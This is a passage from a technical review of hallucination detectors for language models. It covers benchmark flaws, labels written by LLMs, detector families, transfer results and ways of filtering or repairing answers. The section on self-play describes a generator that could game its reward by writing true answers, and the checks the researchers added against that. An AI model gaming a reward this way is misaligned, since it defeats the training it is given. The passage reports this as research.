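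Several of the paper's own results suggest that HaluBench isn't so clean. The text baseline scores 0.77 on it in the main table, although a diagram gives about 0.50. The 0.77 is higher than the baseline's 0.69 on TruthfulQA, one of the datasets the paper describes as flawed. DRIFT also scored 0.73 on HaluBench after training on HaluEval, but only 0.31 after training on RAGTruth, which is worse than guessing. If HaluBench contained natural errors like RAGTruth's, training on RAGTruth should have produced the higher score. HaluBench may well include induced errors similar to HaluEval's, in which case some of the 0.91 could come from shortcuts too. Settling this would require tracing who or what wrote each false answer.

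The paper also describes RAGTruth as an unsolved benchmark on which every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, but its main table includes one method at 0.78 and another at 0.39. Detectors in other work also do better than chance. The fine-tuned detector in the TRIVIA+ paper reached 0.87 on RAGTruth's questions, and ReDeEP, which also reads activations, reached 0.73 or more.

The difference may be partly because Llama 3.3 wrote none of RAGTruth's responses. Hussain and Kantarcioglu recorded its activations as it read text by other models, so any sign of the original generator's uncertainty could have been lost. ReDeEP's results partly support this. With the larger Llama 2 model, its AUROC was 0.80 on responses that model had written, but 0.73 on responses by all six generators. With the smaller model, the difference was only one point. PARALLAX's small sample may have mattered more, since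 it used 500 responses from RAGTruth for both training and testing.

### Labels written by a language model

A detector's score can also be too high because the test labels are wrong in the same way as the detector. Chen and colleagues tested this by replacing the human labels in TRIVIA+ with a language model's verdicts, which matched the human labels 74.9% of the time. For comparison, they also reversed 15% of the human labels at random. These are the F1 scores:

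| Detector | Human labels | Language model's labels | 15% of human labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge with three examples | 0.692 | 0.929 | 0.613 |
| LLM judge with an improved prompt | 0.670 | 0.912 | 0.607 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude | 0.675 | 0.763 | 0.611 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 0.663 | 0.708 | 0.620 |

The first judge's score rose from 0.69 to 0.93 only because the labels changed. The new labels apparently came from the same model as the judge, with nearly the same instructions, so the higher score mostly shows that the model's outputs are consistent with each other. Random mistakes in the labels instead made every detector look worse than it was.

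The fine-tuned detector's F1 rose for another reason, even though its accuracy fell from 73% to 69%. The language model labelled nearly half of the answers unfaithful, compared with 35% for the annotators, and a higher base rate of unfaithful answers raises F1.

Any dataset labelled by a model, such as HaluEval-Wild, where GPT-4 judged the answers, may contain labelling mistakes that favour a particular detector. Checking a sample of the labels by hand helps, but an average accuracy doesn't show whether the remaining mistakes favour one detector over another. Using a judge from a different model family than the detector would remove the most obvious source of shared mistakes, though different models can still make the same ones.

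Mistakes in the training labels had less effect. Training on the language model's labels lowered the fine-tuned detector's F1 from 0.66 to about 0.64, and each of three other kinds of mistake lowered it to about 0.63. Two of those three imitated careless annotators. With only 645 test answers, differences this small could be due to chance. The two judges that used labelled examples in their prompts were hardly affected.

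### Labels from word overlap

Some researchers label an answer by counting the words it shares with a correct answer. *ROUGE-L*, a measure designed for summaries, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. If that sequence has *k* words, the answer has *m* and the correct answer has *n*, the score is 2*k* / (*m* + *n*). Researchers commonly label an answer as hallucinated if it scores below 0.3.

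This rule can label a correct answer as hallucinated because it is too long. Suppose the correct answer is "Paris" and a model writes, "The capital of France is Paris." The shared sequence has one word, so the score is 2 / (6 + 1), or 0.29, and the answer fails. The rule can also accept a false answer. If the correct answer is "October 7, 2014", then "October 7, 2015" shares two of its three words and passes with a score of 0.67.

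*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tests how much the labelling method affects detectors' scores. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answered questions from three datasets, and the researchers labelled the answers once with ROUGE-L and once with GPT-4o-mini as a judge with access to the correct answers. They then scored the same detectors against both sets of labels.

The largest fall was for perplexity, a detector that treats an answer as doubtful if the generator gave its words low probability. For Mistral's answers to questions from Google searches, perplexity's AUROC fell from 0.852 with ROUGE-L labels, which looks useful, to 0.584 with the judge's labels, which is not far above chance. The paper reports this as a drop of 45.9% because it divides the difference by the lower score. Dividing by the starting score, as is usual, gives 31.5%.

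Other detectors were affected much less. Perplexity's average over the three datasets rose from 0.715 to 0.725 for Llama's answers. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary, fell from 0.782 to 0.712 for Mistral and rose from 0.751 to 0.760 for Llama. The choice of labels therefore changes which detector looks best, but some methods keep their gains.

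The gap was often smaller when the prompt included five examples of the expected answers. For eRank, a method based on Llama's activations, the average difference between the two kinds of label shrank from 0.127 to 0.029. Given examples, a model tends to write short answers in the same format as the correct ones, so ROUGE-L marks fewer true answers wrong because of extra words.

Three people also judged each of 200 answers by Mistral. The table treats an incorrect answer or a refusal as false:

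| Labelling method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.6% | 95.7% |
| ROUGE-L | 40.1% | 95.7% |

Both methods found nearly all the answers that people considered false. But people accepted about 60% of the answers that ROUGE-L labelled false, compared with 26% of those the judge labelled false. The paper's discussion reverses this in places, saying that ROUGE has high precision but misses many errors.

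The researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so these percentages may not apply to a random sample. The sample must also have included some answers on which the methods agreed. Otherwise, exactly one method would have caught each false answer, and their recall figures would have added up to 100%.

GPT-4o-mini is the better labeller here, but a quarter of the answers it labelled false were not false. Counting refusals as hallucinations is also questionable, since an answer such as "I don't know" contains no false claim. A detector could score higher by recognising the wording of refusals.

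### When length is a real sign of error

*The Illusion of Progress* also reports that simple measures of answer length can match or beat semantic entropy. This is easy to explain when the labels come from ROUGE-L, because those labels depend on length. But length may also be a real sign of error. If each claim in an answer independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, an answer with ten claims has about a 40% chance of containing an error.

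In RAGTruth and HalluTruthQA-4K, longer answers are more likely to contain natural errors. A detector that estimated a higher chance of error for longer answers would be relying on a real tendency of the generator, and a developer who only wanted to choose answers for human review could reasonably use that detector.

In PHANTOM, by contrast, the same model wrote a true and a false answer to the same question. These answers differ in length because of how the researchers had the model write them, and nothing suggests that the difference would be as large when a model answers normally.

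Even where length helps predict which answers are false, measuring it doesn't check whether they are true. A rule that flagged every answer of 16 to 30 words in HalluTruthQA-4K would be wrong about 41% of the time, and it couldn't identify the false claim in any of them. It could also fail if a developer asked the generator for shorter answers, since a one-word answer can be false too.

Removing every difference in length between true and false answers would make a dataset of natural errors less realistic, but keeping those differences can inflate the score of a detector that only counts words. Researchers could keep the natural answers and report the score of a rule that uses only length beside each detector's score. They could also compare true and false answers of about the same length, where that rule would do no better than chance but a detector that checks the claims should still do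 well.

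## How do detectors work, and do they transfer to new models and subjects?

Most detectors compare a claim with a source text, ask a language model for a verdict, look for disagreement among repeated answers, or read the generator's internal activations. A false answer from *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) can show how each of these four methods works. The question is about the year of death of the English chemist who discovered thallium independently of Claude-Auguste Lamy. The false answer correctly names William Crookes but puts his death in 1905 instead of 1919.

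### Comparing a claim with a source

A detector in the first family needs a source, such as an encyclopedia entry on Crookes. A program splits the answer into claims, and a classifier estimates the probability that the source supports each one. "Crookes discovered thallium independently of Lamy" should score high, and "Crookes died in 1905" should score low. If the source gives no date of death, even the correct year should score low, because the classifier only checks faithfulness to the source.

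MiniCheck (2024) is a well-known classifier of this kind. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that MiniCheck's developers used Llama 3.1 405B, a very large language model, to write 35,000 training examples, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on them. AlignScore, an older classifier, has only 355 million parameters but was trained on 4.7 million examples. Both take little computing power to run because they return a verdict without writing any reasoning.

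MiniCheck also introduced LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines 11 datasets of claims and documents, including RAGTruth. Other researchers found that 9.1% of its examples were ambiguous and 6.6% were mislabeled. Si and colleagues used a cleaned version, along with HoVer, a set of claims that take several steps to check. Over these 12 datasets, MiniCheck has an average macro-F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims) of 80.7%, compared with 76.1% for GPT-4o as a prompted judge and 75.6% for AlignScore.

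### Language models as judges

An LLM judge can read the same source and also write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. For the Crookes answer, it might quote the passage's "1919" and flag "1905" as a contradiction. A general-purpose model needs only a prompt to do this. If there is no source, it has to rely on what it learned about Crookes in training.

Developers also fine-tune smaller models as judges. Lynx, with 8 billion parameters, gives yes-or-no verdicts on answers generated from retrieved documents. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD*, cite an accuracy of 86% for Lynx on HaluEval's questions, and measured 60% on the dialogue and 68% on the summaries. The lower scores suggest poor transfer from questions to other tasks, although for the dialogue they put everything in Lynx's question field and left its source-text field empty, which may have lowered that score.

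FaithLens also has 8 billion parameters, and it writes an explanation for the user as well as a verdict. Si and colleagues trained it in four steps:

1. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, wrote reasoning, an explanation and a verdict for public examples that already had labels.
2. The researchers removed examples with a wrong verdict, an unhelpful explanation or little to add to the variety of the set. These filters cut the training data from 52,000 examples to 28,000.
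3. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples that had passed the filters.
4. They continued with reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for a correct verdict, for the right format, and for an explanation that led an untrained Llama 3.1 8B to the correct verdict.

The last reward is a loose test of an explanation's quality, because an explanation that only announced the right verdict could earn it too. The training did make the verdicts much better. The original Llama model averaged 56.3% on the 12 datasets and FaithLens averaged 86.4%, slightly more than the 86.1% for GPT-5.2, a general model from late 2025. But GPT-5.2 scored higher on seven of the 12 datasets and FaithLens on only four, so the higher average doesn't make FaithLens the better judge overall. Si and colleagues estimate that 1,200 checks cost $15.30 with GPT-5.2 and $0.10 with FaithLens.

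### Agreement among repeated answers

The third family needs neither a source nor training data. The detector has the generator answer the same question several more times, with some randomness in its choice of words. SelfCheckGPT compares each sentence of the original answer with the new answers. In one version, a small model estimates the probability that each new answer contradicts the sentence, and the sentence's score is the average of these probabilities.

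Semantic entropy instead measures how widely the new answers vary in meaning. A small model groups answers that imply each other, so "He died in 1919" and "1919" count as the same answer. If p_c is the total probability of the answers in group c, then

H = −Σ p_c · log p_c

Suppose the generator answers the Crookes question five more times and gives 1905, 1919, 1919, 1910 and 1932. If the answers have equal weight, the four distinct dates have probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, and the entropy is 1.33. This is a strong warning, since the maximum for five answers is 1.61. SelfCheckGPT would also flag the original "1905" because four of the five new answers contradict it.

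Now suppose the generator outputs "1905" every time. All the answers fall into one group with probability 1, so the entropy is 0, and SelfCheckGPT finds no contradictions. A generator that always output the correct year would get the same scores, so neither changing the threshold nor taking more samples can separate the two cases. A generator might repeat an error like this because the wrong date was common in its training text, as with the popular misconceptions in TruthfulQA.

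### Probes on internal activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. SAPLMA (2023) is a probe, a small neural network that tries to predict from these activations whether a statement is true. Its developers trained it on a model's activations for statements labelled true or false, about subjects such as cities, animals and chemical elements.

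For the Crookes answer, the probe would use the activations from the words that include "1905". It could catch the error even if the generator made it every time, as long as the activations resembled those for other false statements in the probe's training data. But if the generator had learned "1905" as firmly as correct dates, the activations might look like those for a true statement.

A probe adds very little computation, because the generator produces the activations anyway. But developers need access to the generator's internals, which companies usually don't give to outside users. They also need labelled examples for each generator, because a probe trained on one model's activations doesn't work on another's.

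| Family | What it needs | Training data | Added cost | Does it catch "1905"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | A source | 35,000 examples for MiniCheck | A small model checks each claim | Yes, if the source covers Crookes |
| Judge | The answer, preferably with a source | None, or 28,000 examples for FaithLens | A large or small model writes a verdict | If the source gives the year or the judge has learned it |
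| Repeated answers | The generator | None | Several more answers, then comparisons | Not if the generator always says it |
| Probe | The generator's activations | Labelled text for that generator | Very little | Only if the activations reveal it |

### Sixteen detectors on 17 datasets

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of the last two families. It scores 16 detectors on the same answers, which four open-weight models gave to questions from 17 datasets, including ones on mathematics, programming, summarization and the use of software tools. Methods based on repetition also use five extra answers per question. The benchmark doesn't include classifiers like MiniCheck or separate judges like Lynx, although in one method the model judges its own answer.

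These are average AUROCs over the 17 datasets for seven of the detectors:

| Detector | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator states its confidence | 58.0% | 63.8% | 59.5% | 61.8% |
| Generator judges its own answer | 67.2% | 69.7% | 71.8% | 70.6% |
| Perplexity of the answer | 66.4% | 73.2% | 64.8% | 68.6% |
| SelfCheckGPT (contradictions) | 67.9% | 69.6% | 62.5% | 62.2% |
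| Semantic entropy | 62.1% | 60.3% | 58.8% | 58.4% |
| SAPLMA | 74.5% | 78.4% | 75.7% | 73.3% |
| MIND (another probe) | 75.5% | 75.7% | 74.2% | 75.7% |

Of these seven, SAPLMA and MIND had the highest averages with every generator. Results for the other methods that read activations varied widely, so access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee a good detector. PRISM averaged 78.3% with Llama 3.1 8B, ahead of MIND, while CCS averaged 57–60%, depending on the generator. Subject matter also makes a large difference. SAPLMA scored 86–93% on tool use but only 57–67% on news summaries, where none of the 16 detectors reached 70% with any of the four generators.

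Semantic entropy's AUROC was 11 to 25 points lower, depending on the generator, on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, than on TriviaQA, which contains ordinary trivia questions. This drop would be expected if models often repeat the same misconception. On TruthfulQA, semantic entropy scored between 54% and 60%, while SAPLMA scored between 75% and 86%. But SAPLMA had been trained on other TruthfulQA questions, and the test set is small (154 answers for Llama 3.2 3B), so the size of the gap between the two methods is uncertain.

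Li, Fang and colleagues used 60% of each dataset for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, so the probes were trained and tested on the same kind of questions, with answers from the same generator. The scores can indicate whether the method works on a new subject after somebody labels new examples and retrains the probe, but not whether a trained probe works on a subject it hasn't trained on.

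A smaller run in the same paper suggests that probes do worse with less labelled data. To measure running time, the researchers used at most 100 examples from each of four datasets, which left about 60 per dataset for training. SAPLMA averaged 58%, compared with about 72% on the same datasets in the main test. The score for perplexity, which needs no training, did not fall. These averages are rough because each dataset had only about 20 test answers. Semantic entropy took 444 seconds per 100 examples and SAPLMA took about 5, mostly because semantic entropy requires generating five extra answers.

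GPT-4o-mini compared each answer with reference answers and labelled it correct, a hallucination or an abstention. Abstentions don't count in the scores. Li, Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the labels aren't human-certified. In *The Illusion of Progress*, people accepted about a quarter of the answers that GPT-4o-mini had labelled false. Such mistakes could favour the probes, which are trained on GPT-4o-mini's labels and may learn to predict its mistakes too. For programming problems, running the code would have been a more reliable check.

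Low AUROCs in the benchmark are also somewhat inflated. Li, Fang and colleagues use the test set to choose whether a high or low detector score indicates an error, and none of their published AUROCs is below 50%. On a programming dataset with 33 test answers, random scores would average an AUROC of roughly 59% under this rule.

### HAD's errors by type

Xu and colleagues trained HAD almost entirely on induced errors. They defined 11 types, seven of which concern faithfulness to the request or the source, or consistency within the answer, such as omitting information or contradicting an earlier sentence. The other four concern facts about the world, such as inventing a person or attributing a made-up quotation to a real one.

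HAD consists of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, fine-tuned on about 90,000 examples. To create examples with errors, GPT-4o altered correct texts from tasks including stories, summaries, dialogue and mathematics, adding a given type of error to each. In one example, a list of language models for pre-training includes BERT, GPT-2 and TF-IDF, but TF-IDF is a formula for weighting words. HAD has to name the type of error, mark "TF-IDF" and write a corrected list.

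GPT-4o also checked the altered texts and passed 82% of them. Two people then checked a sample for the test set, apparently drawn from the texts that had passed, and found that only 66% met all the criteria. So perhaps a third of the altered training texts have some flaw, although it may be a wrong error type rather than a wrong verdict.

The table compares GPT-4o, prompted as a judge, with the version of HAD that predicts only whether a text contains a hallucination. Scores are accuracy, except on FaithBench, where they are balanced accuracy.

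| Test set | Errors | HAD (14B) | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAD's own test set | Induced | 87.8% | 63.1% |
| HaluEval questions | Induced | 92.4% | 86.3% |
| HaluEval dialogue | Induced | 82.2% | 73.6% |
| HaluEval summaries | Induced | 84.6% | 71.4% |
| HaluEval general instructions | Natural | 76.6% | 81.3% |
| FaithBench summaries | Natural | 57.7% | 56.3% |

HAD beats GPT-4o on every set of induced errors, including three from a dataset it didn't train on, but its advantage disappears on natural errors. On HaluEval's general instructions, it does worse than a detector that always answers "no", which would score 80.5%. These instructions and some of HAD's training data both come from Alpaca, so unfamiliar subject matter probably isn't the reason. The main change is from errors that GPT-4o made on request to errors that ChatGPT made by itself. Low scores on FaithBench are less surprising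 because it contains only difficult cases.

HAD also has trouble with errors like the one about Crookes. Its F1 on wrongly recalled facts was 36%, and adding a paragraph automatically retrieved from Wikipedia raised this only to 38%. The same addition raised F1 on invented people and things from 81% to 98%. Presumably the paragraph often lacked the fact HAD needed, but if a name was missing from the paragraph, that was already a clue that the name was invented.

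### A generator that learns to fool the detector

GPT-4o's way of writing errors stayed the same throughout HAD's training. Yang and colleagues argue that a detector soon masters a fixed generator's errors and stops improving. In their method, a generator and a detector start from the same model and take turns training. The generator writes false answers to Wikipedia questions from HotpotQA, and the detector checks each one ten times. If it catches a share r of them, the generator's reward is

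1 − r, or 0 if r = 0

A false answer that the detector catches twice in ten attempts therefore scores 0.8. An answer it never catches scores 0, since it may be impossible to detect. The detector then trains on the new false answers and on answers that the original model wrote when told to follow the documents.

The generator can game the reward by writing true answers, which a good detector rarely flags. An answer therefore earns a reward only if it omits the correct one or introduces a name that appears in neither the question nor the documents. The researchers also penalise evasive replies, such as saying only that Crookes was active in the mid-19th century.

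These checks are essential. In a test without the first one, all 500 of the generator's answers earned rewards, but none of the ten the researchers examined was false. With all the checks, 91 of 500 earned rewards, and nine of the ten examined were false. With only ten examined, we can conclude little more than that most of the training answers were probably false.

The detectors improved only slightly on RAGTruth's natural errors. One round raised the average F1 from 78.9% to 80.5% for a fine-tuned Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and from 77.3% to 78.4% for a similar Llama model. Neither improved noticeably on the business overviews, where both already scored over 91%.

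A version of the Qwen detector that writes out its reasoning gained more, from 70.1% to 74.3% over three rounds. Its F1 on the business overviews rose from 72.2% to 81.4%, although the false answers in its new training data were all about Wikipedia questions. So training on induced errors can help with natural errors on another task. But this detector did worse than the one trained only on RAGTruth's human labels, which gave its verdict without reasoning.

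### From RAGTruth to ten other datasets

Yang and colleagues also ran a controlled test of transfer. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on reasoning examples from RAGTruth, then continued its training in two ways. The generator of false answers kept learning in one and stayed fixed in the other, while the detector had the same amount of reinforcement learning in both. They tested every version on LLM-AggreFact. The table separates LLM-AggreFact's relabelled part of RAGTruth from the average of its other ten datasets, calculated from the published macro-F1 scores.

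| Detector | RAGTruth | Other ten datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on RAGTruth | 93.5% | 81.4% |
| After one round, learning generator | 92.4% | 83.0% |
| After two rounds, learning generator | 88.1% | 84.0% |
| After one round, fixed generator | 92.4% | 82.4% |
| After two rounds, fixed generator | 79.4% | 73.0% |
| FaithLens | 86.8% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 89.2% | 86.2% |

After fine-tuning on RAGTruth, the small detector beat GPT-5.2 by four points on that dataset but trailed it by about five on the others. It had apparently learned something specific to RAGTruth, such as patterns in the text from its six generators or the rules its annotators followed. Training on RAGTruth also worked less well for *ToolHACE* than training on its own tool-based answers.

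Two rounds with a learning generator raised the average score on the other ten datasets by 2.6 points but lowered the score on RAGTruth by 5.4. A developer whose generator made errors like those in RAGTruth would have done better to stop after the fine-tuning. With a fixed generator, the second round made the detector much worse on nearly all the datasets. This supports updating the false answers, but the paper reports only one score for each version, and repeating the training might give different results.

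FaithLens transferred better, with the same score on RAGTruth as on the other datasets. It's a larger model and its training data differed in several ways, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered. However, Si and colleagues found that removing their filter for variety lowered the average over all 12 datasets from 86.4% to 85.0% and made the scores less even across datasets.

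### Choosing a judge or a trained detector

A prompted judge is usually enough for a developer who checks a modest number of answers, has few labeled examples, or expects the subject to change. It can be used immediately and doesn't need retraining when the generator changes. On TRIVIA+, a prompted Claude model had a slightly higher F1 than a detector fine-tuned on that dataset.

A small detector is cheaper only above a certain volume of checks. In their cost estimate for FaithLens, Si and colleagues assume a graphics processor costs $0.80 an hour, or $19.20 for a full day, however few answers it checks. At their prices, $19.20 buys about 1,500 checks with GPT-5.2 or about 19,000 with DeepSeek-V3.2, which averaged 84.4%, two points below FaithLens. Running its own detector would therefore save a lot for a service that checks hundreds of thousands of answers a day, but not for an office that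 checks a few hundred.

A trained detector can also be useful at lower volumes if false alarms cause serious problems and the developer has labels for the same task. On RAGTruth's questions, GPT-4o without written reasoning found 88% of the hallucinated answers, but only 33% of the answers it flagged were hallucinated (its precision). The Qwen detector fine-tuned on RAGTruth found 74%, with a precision of 76%. Reasoning raised GPT-4o's precision to 51%, and newer judges may do better. To check whether a trained detector would help, a developer could label a few hundred answers from the generator in use and run both a trained detector and an LLM judge on them.

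## Can a detector remove errors from text without retraining the generator?

A developer can apply a detector to a trained generator in four ways: withhold the answers it flags, generate several answers and choose the one it rates best, rewrite the flagged parts, or guide word choice during generation. All four can lower the share of false statements that users read. But a system can lower that share by answering fewer questions or making fewer claims, so the number of correct answers matters as much as the error rate.

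### Withholding flagged answers

In their TRIVIA+ paper, Chen and colleagues also ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an LLM judge on answers to RAGTruth's questions. It had 48.2% precision, 85.6% recall and 80.6% accuracy. These figures are enough to calculate the effect of withholding every flagged answer.

The published scores, like the other results from this test, imply that about 18% of the answers are unfaithful to the supplied passages. Out of 1,000 answers, 182 would be unfaithful, and the judge would flag 156 of them. At a precision of 48.2%, it would also flag 168 faithful ones, for a total of 324. Removing the flagged answers would leave 676, of which 26 (3.9%) would be unfaithful. These figures are calculated from the published scores, and nobody ran the filtering as an experiment.

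The error rate among the answers that users see would fall from 18% to 3.9%. But the system would withhold 32% of its answers, and slightly more than half of those would be correct. Because withholding adds no answers, it can never raise the number of correct ones, which here would fall from 818 to 650.

The result depends heavily on how often the generator is wrong. The table applies the judge to the error rates that *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports for a slightly reduced version of RAGTruth's question set. It assumes that, in every case, the judge catches 85.6% of false answers and wrongly flags 20.5% of sound ones.

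| False answers before | Answers withheld | Share of withheld answers that are sound | False answers among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4% (GPT-4) | 23% | 84% | 0.8% |
| 18.2% (the judge's test) | 32% | 52% | 3.9% |
| 29.6% (all six generators) | 40% | 36% | 7.1% |
| 51.2% (Llama 2 7B) | 54% | 19% | 16% |

With GPT-4, the system would discard about five correct answers for every false one. With Llama 2 7B, most of the withheld answers would be false, but so would one in six of the remaining answers. Assuming constant rates may also make the GPT-4 row too optimistic, since a better generator's errors could well be harder to catch.

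In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) give actual counts for a different detector, a Llama 2 13B model they fine-tuned on RAGTruth. They ran it on 2,700 test responses from all three of the dataset's tasks. It flagged 916 responses, and human annotators had found errors in 740 of those. Of the 1,784 it didn't flag, 203 contained errors. Withholding the flagged responses would reduce the share of responses with errors from 34.9% to 11.4%.

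This detector flags about as many responses as the judge does in the calculation, but only 19% of the responses it flags are sound, partly because the base rate is almost twice as high. The researchers also used the best of five training runs, so a typical run would probably do somewhat worse.

### Choosing between two answers

If the system has a second answer ready, it doesn't have to leave the user with nothing. Niu and colleagues tested this with their own detector, a version of Llama 2 13B that they had fine-tuned on RAGTruth. For each of 450 test items, they took the stored responses of two generators with similar error rates and chose one of them by one of three rules:

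- choose at random
- choose the response with fewer flagged spans, and at random if there is a tie
- choose a response with no flagged spans, and give no answer if there isn't one

| Generators | Rule | Items answered | Responses with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B | Random | 450 | 52.4% |
| | Fewer flagged spans | 450 | 41.1% |
| | No flagged spans | 328 | 19.3% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Random | 450 | 9.8% |
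| | Fewer flagged spans | 450 | 5.6% |
| | No flagged spans | 448 | 4.8% |

Choosing the response with fewer flagged spans made the system more accurate. The system still answered every item, and with the weaker pair the number of sound responses rose from about 214 to 265. It also had lower error rates than always using the better generator in each pair, which would have given 51.8% and 9.3%.

For the weaker pair, the strictest rule reduced the error rate from 41.1% to 19.3% solely by declining to answer 122 items. Nearly all the declined responses must have contained errors, because the remaining 328 still included about 265 sound ones, the same number as before. Users would therefore get no more correct answers, though the lower error rate may still be worth having.

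The chosen responses may also have contained less information. Longer responses in RAGTruth tend to contain more errors, so choosing responses with fewer flagged spans will tend to favor shorter ones. The published results don't include the length or usefulness of the chosen responses.

The detector also had the advantage of training on responses from the same six generators. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) points out that RAGTruth stores only one response per generator and prompt, even though the generators' output is partly random. A generator whose stored response contains an error might have produced a correct one on most other attempts.

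### Why more candidates can make things worse

Niu and colleagues suggest generating more candidates when neither response passes. This would let the system answer more often, but many of the added answers could be false.

Suppose a generator gets a hard question wrong 95% of the time, and the system retries until Chen and colleagues' judge passes an answer. The judge passes 14.4% of false answers and 79.5% of sound ones. In 1,000 attempts, about 137 false answers and 40 sound ones would pass, so the user would receive a false answer about 77% of the time. If the system made only one attempt, it would usually withhold the answer.

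Choosing the highest-scoring candidate from a large number can be worse still. Suppose that 60% of candidates are sound and 35% contain errors to which the detector gives low scores. The other 5% contain errors that it scores above even the sound answers, perhaps because a wrong date sits in a sentence otherwise copied from the source. With n independent candidates, the chosen answer is false if any candidate has one of these well-hidden errors, or if all of them have obvious ones:

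P(false) = 1 − 0.95ⁿ + 0.35ⁿ

| Candidates | Chosen answer is false |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 19% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 92% |

Generating a few candidates helps because at least one is likely to be free of obvious errors. After that, each new candidate mainly adds another chance of an error that the detector misses. These percentages are invented, and the outcome depends on how the detector scores the errors it misses. If it scored them the same as correct answers instead of higher, the error rate would level off at about 8%.

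In either case, the remaining errors are the ones the detector misses. A developer who measured progress with the same detector would see scores improve with every added candidate, even while the answers got worse. To notice the problem, the developer would need people, or at least a different detector, to check a sample of the chosen answers.

### Rewriting the flagged parts

Rewriting keeps the answer and changes only the words that seem wrong. *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (Mishra, Asai and colleagues, 2024) introduces FAVA, a system that does this. It retrieves five Wikipedia passages related to a text, then a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B marks the errors and suggests changes. If a text gives Lionel Messi's birthday as June 12, FAVA should replace "12" with "24". If a whole sentence is invented or can't be verified, FAVA should delete it.

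ChatGPT and GPT-4 inserted six kinds of errors into about 35,000 accurate passages, and FAVA was trained to restore the originals.

Mishra and colleagues tested the edits on biographies written by three generators. They scored the biographies with FActScore, which splits a text into single facts and calculates the share that Wikipedia supports.

| Generator | Before editing | After FAVA | After ChatGPT with retrieved passages |
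|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 66.7% | 70.0% | 62.7% |
| Alpaca 13B | 42.5% | 51.8% | 43.9% |
| Alpaca 7B | 38.8% | 43.2% | 39.2% |

FAVA improved all three, while ChatGPT made its own biographies worse when it tried to correct them. With only one retrieved passage, FAVA raised Alpaca 13B's score by 1.7 points instead of 9.3.

However, correcting a false fact and deleting it both raise FActScore. A biography with ten facts, six of them true, scores 60%. Correcting two false facts raises the score to 80%. Deleting them raises it to 75%, although the reader learns nothing new. A gain of three to nine points could come from either kind of edit.

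People who checked 50 of FAVA's outputs judged 63.5% of its edits correct, compared with 17.2% for ChatGPT with retrieval. So more than a third of FAVA's edits were wrong, and a wrong edit can damage a true sentence. Better detectors may reduce such mistakes, although an editor also has to find the right replacement. In *FRED* (2025), a fine-tuned version of the small model Phi-4 identified the errors in FAVA's dataset better than OpenAI's o3.

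Mulakkayala and colleagues measured how much text remains after repair. They split the 916 flagged RAGTruth responses into 7,926 claims and had Qwen 2.5 32B estimate the probability that the source supported each one. If the probability was below 50%, they repaired the claim in one of three ways. One claim was that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison", but the source didn't support the date of the arrest.

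- **Deleting** removed the whole claim, including the correct sentence length.
- **Replacing** inserted the source's own sentence, "She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison."
- **Rewriting** produced "She could face 15 years in prison."

Each repair had to pass a second check. If a rewrite failed, the system tried a replacement, and if that failed too, it deleted the claim. Three LLM judges then looked for errors in the repaired responses. Some of these figures were calculated from the published differences.

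| Repair | Text kept | Faulty according to Qwen 2.5 | Faulty according to Llama 3.1 | Faulty according to Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% | 99.2% |
| Deleting | 64% | 54.4% | 65.3% | 95.0% |
| Replacing | 75% | 61.9% | 69.1% | 96.4% |
| Rewriting | 80% | 65.2% | 70.5% | 97.7% |

The method that removed the most text also left the fewest responses with errors. Even the rewriting method deleted 1,642 of the 3,014 doubtful claims, or 54%. Much of the improvement therefore came from deleting text. The experiment did not test deleting the same amount of text at random, which would also have removed some errors.

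The text that remains isn't always useful either. In one restaurant overview, the system replaced a claim about the ambience with a sentence from the source about the menu being "too scattered and overwhelming". This counts as kept text, but the reader no longer learns anything about the ambience.

The system also edited 83.5% of the 176 flagged responses that human annotators had considered clean, and deletion removed a quarter of their text on average. Qwen had flagged too many claims. Its precision was only 40% among those that the researchers could match to the human labels. Some of these edits may have removed errors that the annotators missed, but the study can't show how many.

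All three judges rank the methods in the same order, and this agreement is better evidence than any of the percentages. Gemma labelled 97.7% of the clean responses faulty before any repair, so its verdicts contain almost no information about which responses needed repair. Mulakkayala and colleagues warn that a repair system can score arbitrarily well on a measure of hallucination by deleting enough text, and they call for people to judge whether the repaired answers are still useful.

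### Steering the choice of words

In HaDes's online setting, the detector reads only the text so far, as it would have to in a system that acts before the generator finishes its answer. *REAL Sampling*, a 2024 paper by Chang, Peng and colleagues, describes a method that predicts error and uses the prediction to limit which word can come next.

Generators commonly use top-p sampling, which picks the next word at random from the most probable words, up to a total probability of p. A low p avoids unlikely words, which are more often wrong, but makes the text repetitive. REAL sampling adjusts p at every step, lowering it when the generator seems to lack the relevant information and raising it when many continuations would be fine.

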